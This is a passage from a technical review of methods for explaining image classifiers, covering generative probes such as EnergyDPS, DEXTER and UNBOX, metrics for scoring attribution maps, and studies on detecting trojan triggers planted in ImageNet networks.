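The study judges older methods against the tilted distribution. Activation maximization returns only the peak of such a distribution, with a penalty in place of p(x). The peak can look nothing like a typical sample. For example, if every pixel varies independently around mid-grey according to a bell curve, the most probable image is plain grey, but every sample looks like static.

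Searching only for what activates a feature most strongly can miss other things it responds to. For one feature of the DINOv3 network, the pictures with the strongest activation all contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. Pictures with moderate activation showed green, court-like surfaces with line markings, often without a clear ball, so a search for the maximum might have missed the court.

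Searching a dataset for photographs that score above a threshold avoids strange pictures, but the result can change abruptly with the threshold. Suppose 80% of the snow-and-dog photographs in a collection show a sled. With the toy classifier, a threshold of 3.9 keeps all the snow-and-dog photographs, but a threshold of 4.1 keeps only those with a sled, so the share with a sled rises from 80% to 100%. The tilted distribution changes smoothly with β and stays closer to p for the same average score. In a two-dimensional simulation with an average score of 7, the total variation distance from p (the largest difference in the probability of any event) was 0.51 for the tilted distribution and 0.62 for the thresholded one.

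The criticism of thresholds is weaker for classes than for internal features, because a classifier either outputs a label or doesn't, while an internal feature has no natural cut-off. A threshold at the classifier's own cut-off selects exactly the pictures that it gives the label, and an auditor may well want to see those.

Prompt search has a different problem, the text bottleneck: it can reach only the distributions that some prompt produces. If a prompt produces r and meets the target score, the identity above implies that r is further from p than q is, by at least KL(r‖q). The gap is zero only if the prompt reproduces q. With the first generator, for example, "dogs in snow" might produce a sled 80% of the time and "dogs in snow with a sled" nearly always, with no prompt producing one 92% of the time.

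That loss is small, but it would be larger for a texture that has no name, such as the foliage that UNBOX failed to capture for "howler monkey". For class scores, the prompt can name the class, which is enough to describe core features. But a prompt search is most useful when it finds a spurious feature, and the class name may not help describe one.

### EnergyDPS and its comparison with older methods

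EnergyDPS, the study's own method, tries to sample from q without using text. At each denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the finished picture x̂₀ from the current noisy picture xᵢ. The program computes the score of this prediction, passes the gradient back to xᵢ, and adds it to the ordinary update:

xᵢ₋₁ = x′ᵢ₋₁ + ζᵢβ∇s(x̂₀),

where x′ᵢ₋₁ is the result of an ordinary denoising step and ζᵢ is a step size. Because the score comes from a predicted clean picture, the network under study needs no training on noisy ones.

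Exact sampling would require the ratio between the tilted and ordinary distributions at every noise level. This ratio is unknown, so EnergyDPS uses the gradient above instead. In the experiments, the program also switched off the guidance whenever the score passed a cap. The pictures are therefore only approximately a sample from q, and the odds comparison above would also be approximate.

The researchers compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, extracted with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two language models then rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each method's four pictures per feature showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had made them. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality.

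| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

The human averages here cover all four raters. The averages in the study's summary (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match those of the first three raters.

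Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, but by very different margins. One rater gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The result is reasonable evidence that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures of internal features at a given activation. It is weak evidence about class scores, which the comparison did not include. It also does not isolate the effect of the text bottleneck, because the methods also used different image models, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet for EnergyDPS and Stable Diffusion for DiffExplainer.

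The researchers concede that the explanations depend on the chosen prior. When they replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, the image-quality score QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and another, NRQM, barely changed. Neither score measures whether the tennis feature, for example, turned into something resembling a face. Asking the same raters to describe both sets of pictures would have tested this dependence more directly. The researchers also warn that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the network uses but that does not look natural.

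One experiment measured how far steering moves pictures from the generator's ordinary output, using a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes. The distance was 0.3 for two unsteered samples, and 30, 49 and 65 for steered samples with average activations of about 6, 10 and 16. The score therefore moves the pictures a long way from the generator's defaults.

But a high score also leaves much of the picture undetermined. In the other experiment, the researchers steered towards one feature while also steering towards a caption about a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the content of the pictures changed completely. An ordinary probe has no such caption, so the generator fills in whatever the score leaves open.

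### Bees, flowers and text-to-image models

Pennisi and colleagues direct the objection at GANs. For the "bee" class, for example, DiffExplainer generated flowers and the GAN-based method generated bees. The GAN had been trained on the same kind of photographs as the classifier, in which bees tend to sit on flowers. They argue that searching the GAN's codes can therefore return a bee even when the classifier responds to the flower. An auditor who sees the bee will conclude that nothing is wrong with the classifier.

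This could well happen, but the bee in the picture doesn't prove that it did. ImageNet has a class for daisies, so a GAN trained on it can presumably draw a flower with no bee. If bees and flowers both raise the classifier's score, the highest-scoring picture should contain both, as it does for the toy classifier. The bee would then belong in the GAN's picture, and DiffExplainer's picture would show that flowers are enough for the label. Comparing the class scores of the two pictures would help to decide, as would erasing the bee from the GAN's picture and running the classifier again.

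Text-to-image models learn from far more varied pictures, so they can draw flowers without bees and dog teams without sleds, but they still have biases of their own. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) examines Stable Diffusion 2 by using it as a classifier. The program adds noise to a photograph, checks which caption best helps the model predict that noise, and treats that caption as the model's answer.

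On 20 ImageNet classes, the model was right 91.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 76.8% when the background had a conflicting colour, to 72.4% when it had a conflicting texture, and to 81.3% when there was no background. OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder but matches pictures to captions directly, scored 97.5% on the originals and 92.0%, 90.1% and 97.1%, respectively, on the altered versions.

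The model had also learned which colours go with which objects. Given a picture of two fruits in their natural colours, it chose the right colour for the named fruit 21% of the time and the other fruit's colour 64% of the time. With unnatural colours, such as orange strawberries, the figures were 62% and 34%. OpenCLIP did even worse on the natural colours, so this failing is not limited to image generators.

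These results suggest that Stable Diffusion ties objects closely to their usual surroundings and colours, but they come from using the model to label images, not to generate them. Some of the dependence on background may come from the scoring rule, which adds up errors over the whole image, so a large background outweighs a small object. Fathi and colleagues give only one example of the effect in generation. When the model redrew a scene containing a table and a round clock from the prompt "a square table and another object", the clock acquired square shapes and the table hardly changed. If that is typical, a word in a prompt can alter something other than the thing it names, which is the same kind of spillover that affects edits. A text-to-image model therefore avoids the narrowness of a GAN, but the objection still applies.

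### DEXTER's misleading-prompt test

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether DEXTER's results might reflect BERT or Stable Diffusion instead of the classifier. They started DEXTER's record of its best words with a misleading one, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and let the search run as usual.

Across the same 30 classes, the classifier gave the target label to an average of 76.8 out of 100 pictures from the finished prompts with the misleading word, compared with 75.4 without it. In a misled run for "patio", the best word changed from "restaurant" to "school", "house", "pool" and finally "residence".

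The search evidently recovers from a bad starting word, which is useful but doesn't answer the objection, because the test changed the starting word but not the image generator. A bad word drops out once another scores better, whereas Stable Diffusion's biases affect every picture throughout the search. If it always puts snow under huskies, "huskies" will score well whatever the starting word was.

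Repeating the sampling doesn't reveal the generator's biases either. For eight classes, the researchers generated 100 pictures from each finished prompt three times, and the standard deviation of the counts was never above 2.5. This shows that the generator is consistent, but it could still put snow under every husky. A better test would be to repeat the search with a different image model and check which words come up again, though two models trained on similar pictures from the web might share biases.

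### Inputs that no natural-image generator draws

A generator can also hide evidence, because if p(x) is zero, q(x) is zero however high the score. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) found many such inputs without a generator, by adjusting white noise until its activations at one stage of a network matched those for a photograph.

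The result is called a model metamer. *MAME* defines metamers as inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. An empty picture, bare snow and dogs on grass are metamers at the toy classifier's output, since all three score 0.

Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random pictures' activations would match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Their accuracy fell towards chance for metamers from the latest stages of all ten vision networks, many of which looked like noise. A penalty that favoured smooth images made one network's metamers easier to recognise, but still much harder than photographs. Adversarial training helped more but still left a clear gap.

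Metamers are stronger evidence than fooling images, which only show that a classifier gives a high score to nonsense. A metamer can look like noise and still reproduce a whole layer's response to a real photograph, such as one of a dog, so every later layer responds to the two images in almost the same way.

A generator trained on natural images will almost never produce such a patch, so a probe that relies on it can't show that the classifier would accept one. Attribution maps of photographs have the same limitation. A developer whose classifier handles only ordinary photographs may accept this limitation in exchange for pictures that people can read.

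The inputs that a natural-image generator hides matter more when comparing two classifiers. Feather and colleagues found that how well people recognised a network's metamers was closely related to how well other networks recognised them. The strangest inputs are therefore largely specific to one network, and probing every network with the same natural-image generator would hide those differences.

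### Different routes to the same score

Pictures made without a learned generator have a problem of their own, because a network may process them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes* on Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. They made pictures for its classes with the method of Olah and colleagues, recorded the activations in every layer, and used a rank correlation to measure their similarity to the activations for photographs of the same class.

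A similarity score of 1 means that two pictures are as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means that they are as similar as photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0, so a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizza are. The similarity rose only in the last third.

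Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat may have unusual colours and textures. Differences in the middle layers matter more, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should trigger the same responses there as a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their conclusion is fair for this method on this network, but pictures from a learned generator might do better. VITAL's pictures would probably pass the check Geirhos and colleagues used, because VITAL copies the activations of photographs. Passing would therefore be weak evidence, and they themselves treat the check as necessary but not sufficient.

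The findings on metamers and on Inception-V1 support opposite choices about how strong the prior should be. A strong prior keeps the pictures close to those the classifier normally handles, but it also adds features typical of the generator's output and excludes whatever looks unnatural. Weakening the prior removes those restrictions, but the classifier may then give the pictures high scores through internal processing that no photograph triggers. Whoever controls a model can also make explanations of either kind misleading.

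Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what can be learned from a function's maximum. Suppose someone knows exactly which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. For neural networks in general, any rule that uses this information to predict the function's other values will be wrong by at least half the function's range in some cases. Always guessing the midpoint of the range is never wrong by more than half the range. The result holds even if the person also knows that the function is monotonic, meaning that it never falls as its inputs rise.

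The two toy scores, 4sh + k and 5shk, show why. Both equal 0 for an empty picture and reach their maximum of 5 with snow, dogs and a sled, so a perfect search for the best picture would return the same image for both classifiers. Yet for snow and dogs without a sled, the first gives 4 and the second gives 0. An auditor can tell the two apart using samples from a tilted distribution, which the theorem does not cover, if the auditor also knows how often the generator draws sleds without steering.

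## How explanations are scored

A saliency map assigns numbers to parts of an image, while a prompt search returns words or new images, so researchers score the two kinds of explanation differently. Both kinds of score are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation describes what the classifier responds to, but many measure something else that is easier to compute.

### Deletion and insertion

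The most popular measures for saliency maps come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). For deletion, a program removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those the map ranks highest, and runs the classifier after each step. The score is the average class probability over all the steps,

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(picture without its top k pixels),

where N is the number of pixels and f is the class probability. A low average is good, because removing the right pixels should destroy the prediction quickly. Insertion adds pixels to a blank or blurred picture in the same order, and a high average is good.

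The two measures can disagree. The toy dog sled classifier scores a picture as 4sh + k, and the full picture has three features that can be removed. The table uses this score in place of the probability.

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Average (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, dogs, sled | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 4, 5 | 3.00 |
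| Snow, sled, dogs | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0, 1, 5 | 2.00 |
| Sled, snow, dogs | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 |

Both measures correctly rank "snow, dogs, sled" above "sled, snow, dogs". But deletion gives its best score to "snow, sled, dogs", which insertion ranks last. Once the snow is gone, the dogs contribute nothing, so removing the sled next lowers the classifier's score faster. Both measures use only the order of the pixels. A map that gives the sled 3.9 points gets the same result as one that gives it 1, if the order is the same.

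*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharper maps and insertion favours more spread-out ones.

The deletion and insertion measures both require a replacement for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred picture, because an oval patch on a plain canvas might look like a balloon.

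In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They found that the deletion ranking changed markedly with the fill, which is what replaces the deleted pixels. They also proved that the best method depends on the fill even for a linear model. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, its weight times its value, so the best methods rank pixels by that product, as occlusion and Integrated Gradients do. Adding random noise to the pixel instead changes the score by an amount that depends on its weight but not its value, so the plain gradient is best. A method that blacks out pixels to make its map therefore has an advantage when the test blacks out pixels too.

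The insertion ranking was much more stable, but that was because about 80% of the score came from pictures unlike anything in the network's training data. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion gives the best score to whichever map most quickly makes the strange starting picture look ordinary. They propose a fill made with MACO, an activation maximization method, which they use to synthesise an image that leaves the network's last internal layer inactive. This fill removes information without making the picture as strange as other effective fills do.

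In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. Sorting pixels gives no usable gradient, so they replace the sort with a smooth approximation. The method is a reasonable way to find pixels that influence the class probability, but because the network is trained for a good deletion score, achieving one shows mainly that the training worked. They rank regions instead of single pixels during training, partly to prevent pixel-level shortcuts, which suggests that a map can score well without meaning much.

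An even more circular test checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the class score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that any method with the completeness property passes automatically.

### Retraining after removal

Deleting pixels can lower the class probability just because the picture looks strange. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact pictures labelled only 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly. A new ResNet-50 trained on damaged pictures had an accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for one trained and tested on intact pictures.

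The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark removes the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch. A map scores higher if accuracy falls further. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. Two methods that combine the maps of several noisy copies of an image, by averaging the squared maps or taking their variance, did much better.

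The retrained network isn't the one the map explains, but Hooker and colleagues reasonably argue that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels very likely mattered to the original network as well. A small fall is harder to interpret. Suppose every dog sled photograph contains snow, dogs and a sled. A correct map of the toy classifier marks the snow and dogs, and ROAR removes them. The retrained network can then learn to recognise the sled, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map gets a poor score.

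A large fall in accuracy can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing half of each photograph in a bird dataset. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered random pixels removed and 28% with one random rectangle removed. ROAR therefore scores the rectangle much higher, although neither choice uses any information about the classifier.

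Blurring a real attribution map cannot add information about the classifier, yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads out the brightest values improved it in 74. A later variant called ROAD, which removes pixels differently, had the same bias. One map may therefore get a better ROAR score than another just because it is smoother.

### Overlap with the object

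Other measures compare the map with a box that a person drew around the object. The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest pixel lies inside the box. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside the box.

These measures penalise a correct map when the classifier relies on the background. In the earlier Grad-CAM map for the toy classifier, the dogs fill one cell with a value of 4, the snow fills ten cells with 0.4 each, and the sled fills one cell with 1. If the box surrounds the sled, it contains only 1 of the map's 9 units of brightness, so the map scores 11%. The map also misses in the pointing game, because its brightest cell is on the dogs. A false map that marked only the sled would score 100% and count as a hit.

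Petsiuk and colleagues raised the same objection, using the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can show that a classifier uses the background. It also partly defends the pointing game. Existing methods often score well, so classifiers must rely substantially on the object, and a new method that scores far worse is probably faulty.

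*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares two ResNet-50s trained to distinguish three kinds of tumour in brain scans. One was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. Its maps overlapped the tumour more, with pointing-game hits rising from 27% to 36% and the share of the map's brightness on the tumour rising from 11% to 18%. Among the faithfulness measures, deletion got worse (0.36 to 0.41), insertion improved (0.73 to 0.78), and a measure that removes whole regions stayed at 0.57. The deletion and insertion changes are no larger than the variation between test splits, so there is no clear evidence that the maps became more faithful.

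Earlier research had also shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. A faithful map might therefore have to mark those parts. For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, yet the map's brightest point fell on the tumour less than 13% of the time. Akter and colleagues don't conclude that the networks use a shortcut, because poor overlap could also come from Grad-CAM. They recommend reporting overlap and faithfulness separately.

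Stefani and colleagues use recordings of where people looked, instead of the box, as ground truth. This lets them answer their question of how closely networks resemble human viewers. But if a classifier relies on the snow and people look at the sled, a faithful map will match the recordings poorly.

### Activation and image quality

The most direct measure for generated pictures is the class score, or the number of pictures that get the intended label, such as DEXTER's average of 75 out of 100. The search is designed to maximise this quantity, so the measure is circular, much as deletion is for a network trained on deletion. Generating new pictures from the finished prompt at least checks that the search didn't depend on one lucky image. But the unrecognisable images that classifiers label with 99.99% confidence would also score very well.

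Researchers therefore measure image quality too. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to compare each picture with the prompts "Good photo." and "Bad photo." Its score is the probability that the picture is closer to the first. Carnemolla and colleagues report scores of 0.94 for DEXTER, 0.89 for DiffExplainer, 0.74 for the GAN-based method of Nguyen and colleagues, and 0.37 for a 2015 method without a learned generator.

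This calculation doesn't use the classifier. Stable Diffusion would probably score just as well with the classifier disconnected, so the figures mostly compare image generators. Carnemolla and colleagues also propose a "semantic" version, which uses the prompts "Good photo of a [class]" and "Bad photo of a [class]". DEXTER scores 0.96 on it. Since both prompts name the class, the effect of the class name may largely cancel out, and a sharp photograph of an empty snowfield might still score well for "dog sled".

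They also asked 100 people to compare generated pictures with the regions that heatmaps from Salient ImageNet had highlighted in real photographs. People more often found DEXTER's pictures similar in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's similar in shape, colour or texture. This test uses attribution maps as the standard for judging generative methods. Pennisi and colleagues had said that the same heatmaps caused errors in the dataset's labels, so a mismatch could be due to an error in the heatmap.

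### Similarity to class names and captions

When a method returns words, researchers can compare them with the name of the class. In the UNBOX study, Carnemolla and colleagues joined the five best words for each of 30 ImageNet classes, used a language model to convert them and the class name into vectors, and measured how similar the vectors were. They repeated the comparison with frequent words from captions of 100 training pictures per class. They also tested how well the words matched validation photographs of the class.

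CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two of the methods in the comparison, label a network's internal units with words. Both need the network's weights and a set of photographs, whereas DEXTER and UNBOX need no photographs. Each cell gives the result for ResNet-50, then for a vision transformer (ViT).

| Source of the words | Similarity to class name | Similarity to training captions | Match with validation photographs |
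|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
| Random words | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
| Words from training captions | | | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Class name | | | 0.90 / 0.90 |

UNBOX does very well for a method that uses only probabilities. It has the highest similarity to class names and captions for the ViT, and it beats DEXTER in every column. CLIP-Dissect leads on ResNet-50, but it has some advantage in matching class names because its vocabulary comes from WordNet, the dictionary that also supplied ImageNet's classes.

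None of this establishes that the words are faithful. Similarity to the class name has the same fault as overlap with the object's box. For the toy classifier, a correct report listing snow and dogs would score lower than a false report that said "dog sled". A program that printed the class name without using the classifier would get a perfect score. In the last column, the class name and the caption words both beat UNBOX, although neither contains any information about the classifier.

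Captions are a somewhat better reference because they mention the snow, but they also mention everything else in the photographs. If spectators appear in every race photograph, a method raises its evaluation score by listing them, whether or not they affect the class score.

Half of the 30 classes are the spurious classes from the DEXTER experiments, so comparing the two halves is a way to check whether low similarity comes from a biased classifier. If the words reflect such biases, their similarity to the class name should be lower in the spurious half, at least for networks that share the biases. An average over all 30 classes hides any difference between the halves.

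### Ratings of written reports

DEXTER comes closer to testing explanations against a known answer. Its four written reports describe age classifiers trained with or without a deliberately added gender imbalance. The table shows the ratings out of 5 that people and GPT-4 gave the reports, and how similar each report is to the one made from the training photographs.

| Report | People | GPT-4 | Similarity to training-photograph report |
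|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties, mostly men | 4.20 | 4.29 | 0.92 |
| Twenties, balanced | 3.89 | 4.80 | 0.85 |
| Fifties, mostly women | 4.10 | 4.63 | 0.91 |
| Fifties, balanced | 3.88 | 4.19 | 0.91 |

Carnemolla and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that GPT-4's ratings and the human ratings are equivalent to within half a point. The averages differ by slightly less than that, but the gap exceeds half a point for two of the four reports. The report that GPT-4 rated highest is one of the two that people rated lowest. Ratings of only four reports are poor evidence that a language model can replace human judges.

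More seriously, the question the raters answered already stated whether the researchers had planted an imbalance. GPT-4 also rated "consistency", which the instructions defined as agreement between the report and that same question. In a blind test, raters would read a report and guess which classifier it described.

Even then, the planted imbalance is in the training photographs. The classifier probably learned it, but confirming this would require testing the classifier on men and women of the same age. Without that test, a report could lose marks for omitting a bias that the classifier doesn't have.

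Agreement with the reports made from training photographs has a similar limit. It shows that DEXTER's generated faces resemble the training faces in ways that a captioning model can detect, which is useful evidence that the image model isn't producing irrelevant pictures, but it doesn't identify which of the shared features the classifier uses. If a classifier had learned only one of the many regularities in its training data, a faithful report should differ from a summary of the data.

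### A common yardstick

Explanations in the form of maps, pictures or words can be compared by turning each into a prediction about the classifier. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that can be adapted for this purpose. For a particular set of changes to the input and a chosen tolerance, an attribution is faithful if it predicts the effect of each change to within that tolerance and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. Covering parts of an image with grey patches fails the training condition for an ordinary image classifier. Realistic edits come closer to meeting it, although they may alter more than the feature named in the explanation.

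Three edits to the toy classifier's full picture are enough to separate a good explanation from a bad one. Removing the snow or the dogs reverses the decision, but removing the sled doesn't. Someone who believes the classifier needs snow and dogs will predict all three results correctly, while someone who believes it needs only the sled will get all three wrong. Overlap with the sled's box and similarity to the class name would both rank the sled explanation higher. The causal concept effect measures the outcomes of such edits directly, so it can test a claim from either family. For a heatmap, a person or program must first decide what the bright region shows, which can introduce errors.

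Any such score also needs a control that shows how well a method can do without the right information. *Probing the Probes* builds one for concept detectors, which are small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's activations. The researchers made a misleading "horse" detector using pictures without horses that an earlier detector had mistaken for horses. Over 148 concepts, detectors made this way were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary ones and 50% for guessing, so 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a detector has learned its concept. For a prompt search, a comparable control would use the class name alone, which is much harder to beat than random words.

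Scoring an explanation also requires a case where the right answer is known. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attribution to a language model's internal features on 100 pairs of texts that differ by one known edit. The attributions should rank the features that the edit changed above randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.52 when the edit removed something and 0.79 when it inserted something. But the measured output moved in the expected direction for only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions, so knowing the edit did not fully establish what the model should have done. Benchmarks that plant a fault in an image classifier have the same problem, so their designers need to confirm that the classifier learned the fault before scoring explanations of it.

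## Experiments that give both kinds of method the same task

Suppose researchers train a network to apply the label "cicada" to any picture that contains a fork. They then know one thing the network has learned about that class, and can check whether a heatmap or a generated picture leads people to the fork. Other experiments leave the network unchanged and ask people to predict its responses. Few of these studies compare the two families of methods directly, because most tested only one family or scored the two differently.

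### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan links a trigger to a wrong label that the researchers choose. They continued training the network for two passes over a slightly altered copy of ImageNet to plant the trojans. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

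| Type of trigger | Example | Share of training pictures altered | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji produces "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin produces "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork produces "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

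Half of the patch and style triggers work on any picture, while the others also need a particular object in it. For example, a green star produces the label "orangutan" only on a picture of a wallet. This interaction is similar to the one between snow and dogs in the toy classifier.

The researchers tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble images. Each method supplied ten pictures per trojan, and 100 people per method tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. No single method raised the success rate above 50%, and none revealed the style triggers. People who saw the combined pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

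Three of the most successful methods search for a patch that produces the target label when pasted into photographs of other things. Two of these, called robust feature-level adversaries, make the patch with an image generator. The third, SNAFUE, looks for pieces of real photographs that the network represents similarly to such patches. Olah's method of searching an image's Fourier spectrum did not convincingly succeed. Visualizations of the internal units that most affect the target class helped less than visualizations of the class score, probably because several units detect a trigger jointly.

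The multiple-choice format can overstate how well a method works. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who saw uninformative pictures sometimes chose the right answer because the noise happened to resemble it more than the alternatives.

They tested attribution separately, on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They pasted the patch triggers into 100 pictures, applied 16 attribution methods, and computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask that equals 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they scored an edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat it, though the plain gradient, LIME and a few others beat it on average by modest margins.

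A correct map can score poorly on this measure, because a network might recognise the smiley from its eyes and mouth alone. If the patch covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, a map that marks a quarter of the patch and nothing else has a correlation of only 0.48. Occlusion removes a block of pixels at a time, so it tends to mark broad areas, which helps its score.

Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis tools achieve more with less information, since they work without any picture of the trigger. But the experiment scored heatmaps by pixel correlation and synthetic pictures by people's answers to a quiz. It shows that many heatmaps locate a visible trigger poorly, and that synthetic pictures sometimes let people recognise a trigger they have never seen. Because nobody took the quiz using heatmaps, it doesn't establish how much the two kinds of method would differ on it.

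### Why attribution needs a picture of the fault

The same study contains a more general argument that doesn't depend on the scores. Like the red flag in the toy example, a trigger can't show up in heatmaps of pictures that lack it, so someone who wants to find one with heatmaps must already have a picture that contains it. The label alone may then be enough to identify the trigger. If a wallet with a green star on it were labeled "orangutan", most people would suspect the star.

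The argument is strongest for patches, which appear only in the altered training pictures. It is weaker for forks, which also appear in ordinary test photographs. ImageNet has over a million training photographs, so relabelling 1 in 1,500 leaves roughly 800 pictures of forks labelled "cicada". An auditor could compute heatmaps for the photographs that the network wrongly labels "cicada". Casper and colleagues didn't try this, because their attribution test used only patches. They also suggest that natural objects may be the most realistic of their triggers, which would make the argument weakest for the planted faults most like real ones.

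### Four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports a contest based on the same benchmark. One challenge was to help crowd workers identify the 12 known triggers more often than the previous best method, which had reached 49%. RFLA-Gen2, a modified robust feature-level adversary, set a new record, but every entry still failed on the style triggers.

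The other challenge was to name four secret triggers by any means. All four were ordinary objects, and the entrants submitted these guesses.

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
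| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |

Prototype Generation is a form of activation maximization with very weak penalties. Its developers found that maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers behind the ordinary features of the class, so they switched to a different objective. This happens because a network that labels carrots "drum" still recognises drums, so a picture that maximises the "drum" score is likely to show a drum. To counter this, FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 penalise triggers that resemble the target class. FEUD then describes its synthetic trigger in words and redraws it with a diffusion model.

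TextCAVs generates no images. Like the concept explanations of Canizales and colleagues, it uses CLIP to turn words into directions in the network's activations. It then measures how fast the class score changes in each direction. The word "dog" has a direction even when the picture shows no dog, so TextCAVs avoids a limitation of saliency maps, which can mark only what is in the picture. Its success therefore narrows the argument against attribution to methods that need a picture of the trigger. A gradient method can avoid that need if the trigger has a name and someone thinks to include that name in the vocabulary.

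The two entries that named all four triggers also both compared the faulty network with one that had no trojans. TextCAVs ranked words by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them, and RFLA-Gen2 looked for differences in the two networks' predictions. An auditor of a real classifier may have no fault-free version to compare it with. Other classifiers trained on the same photographs are a poor substitute because they may share the fault, as do the four networks that mistake bird feeders for hummingbirds. The entrants also knew which four labels to investigate. Five entries and four triggers are too few to determine which method is best.

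Methods that worked well for an expert did not necessarily work as well for crowd workers. For the 12 known triggers, the organisers ranked RFLA-Gen2 first and FEUD second, ahead of TextCAVs (MIT CSAIL, *Challenges and Prizes*).

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

People who took the trigger quiz knew that a trigger existed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who has no particular fault in mind. (Julius Adebayo had also led the randomisation tests of saliency maps.)

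They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they gave one class a false cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To confirm that the network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes, and called the network faulty only if more than 85% of those pictures switched to the cue's class.

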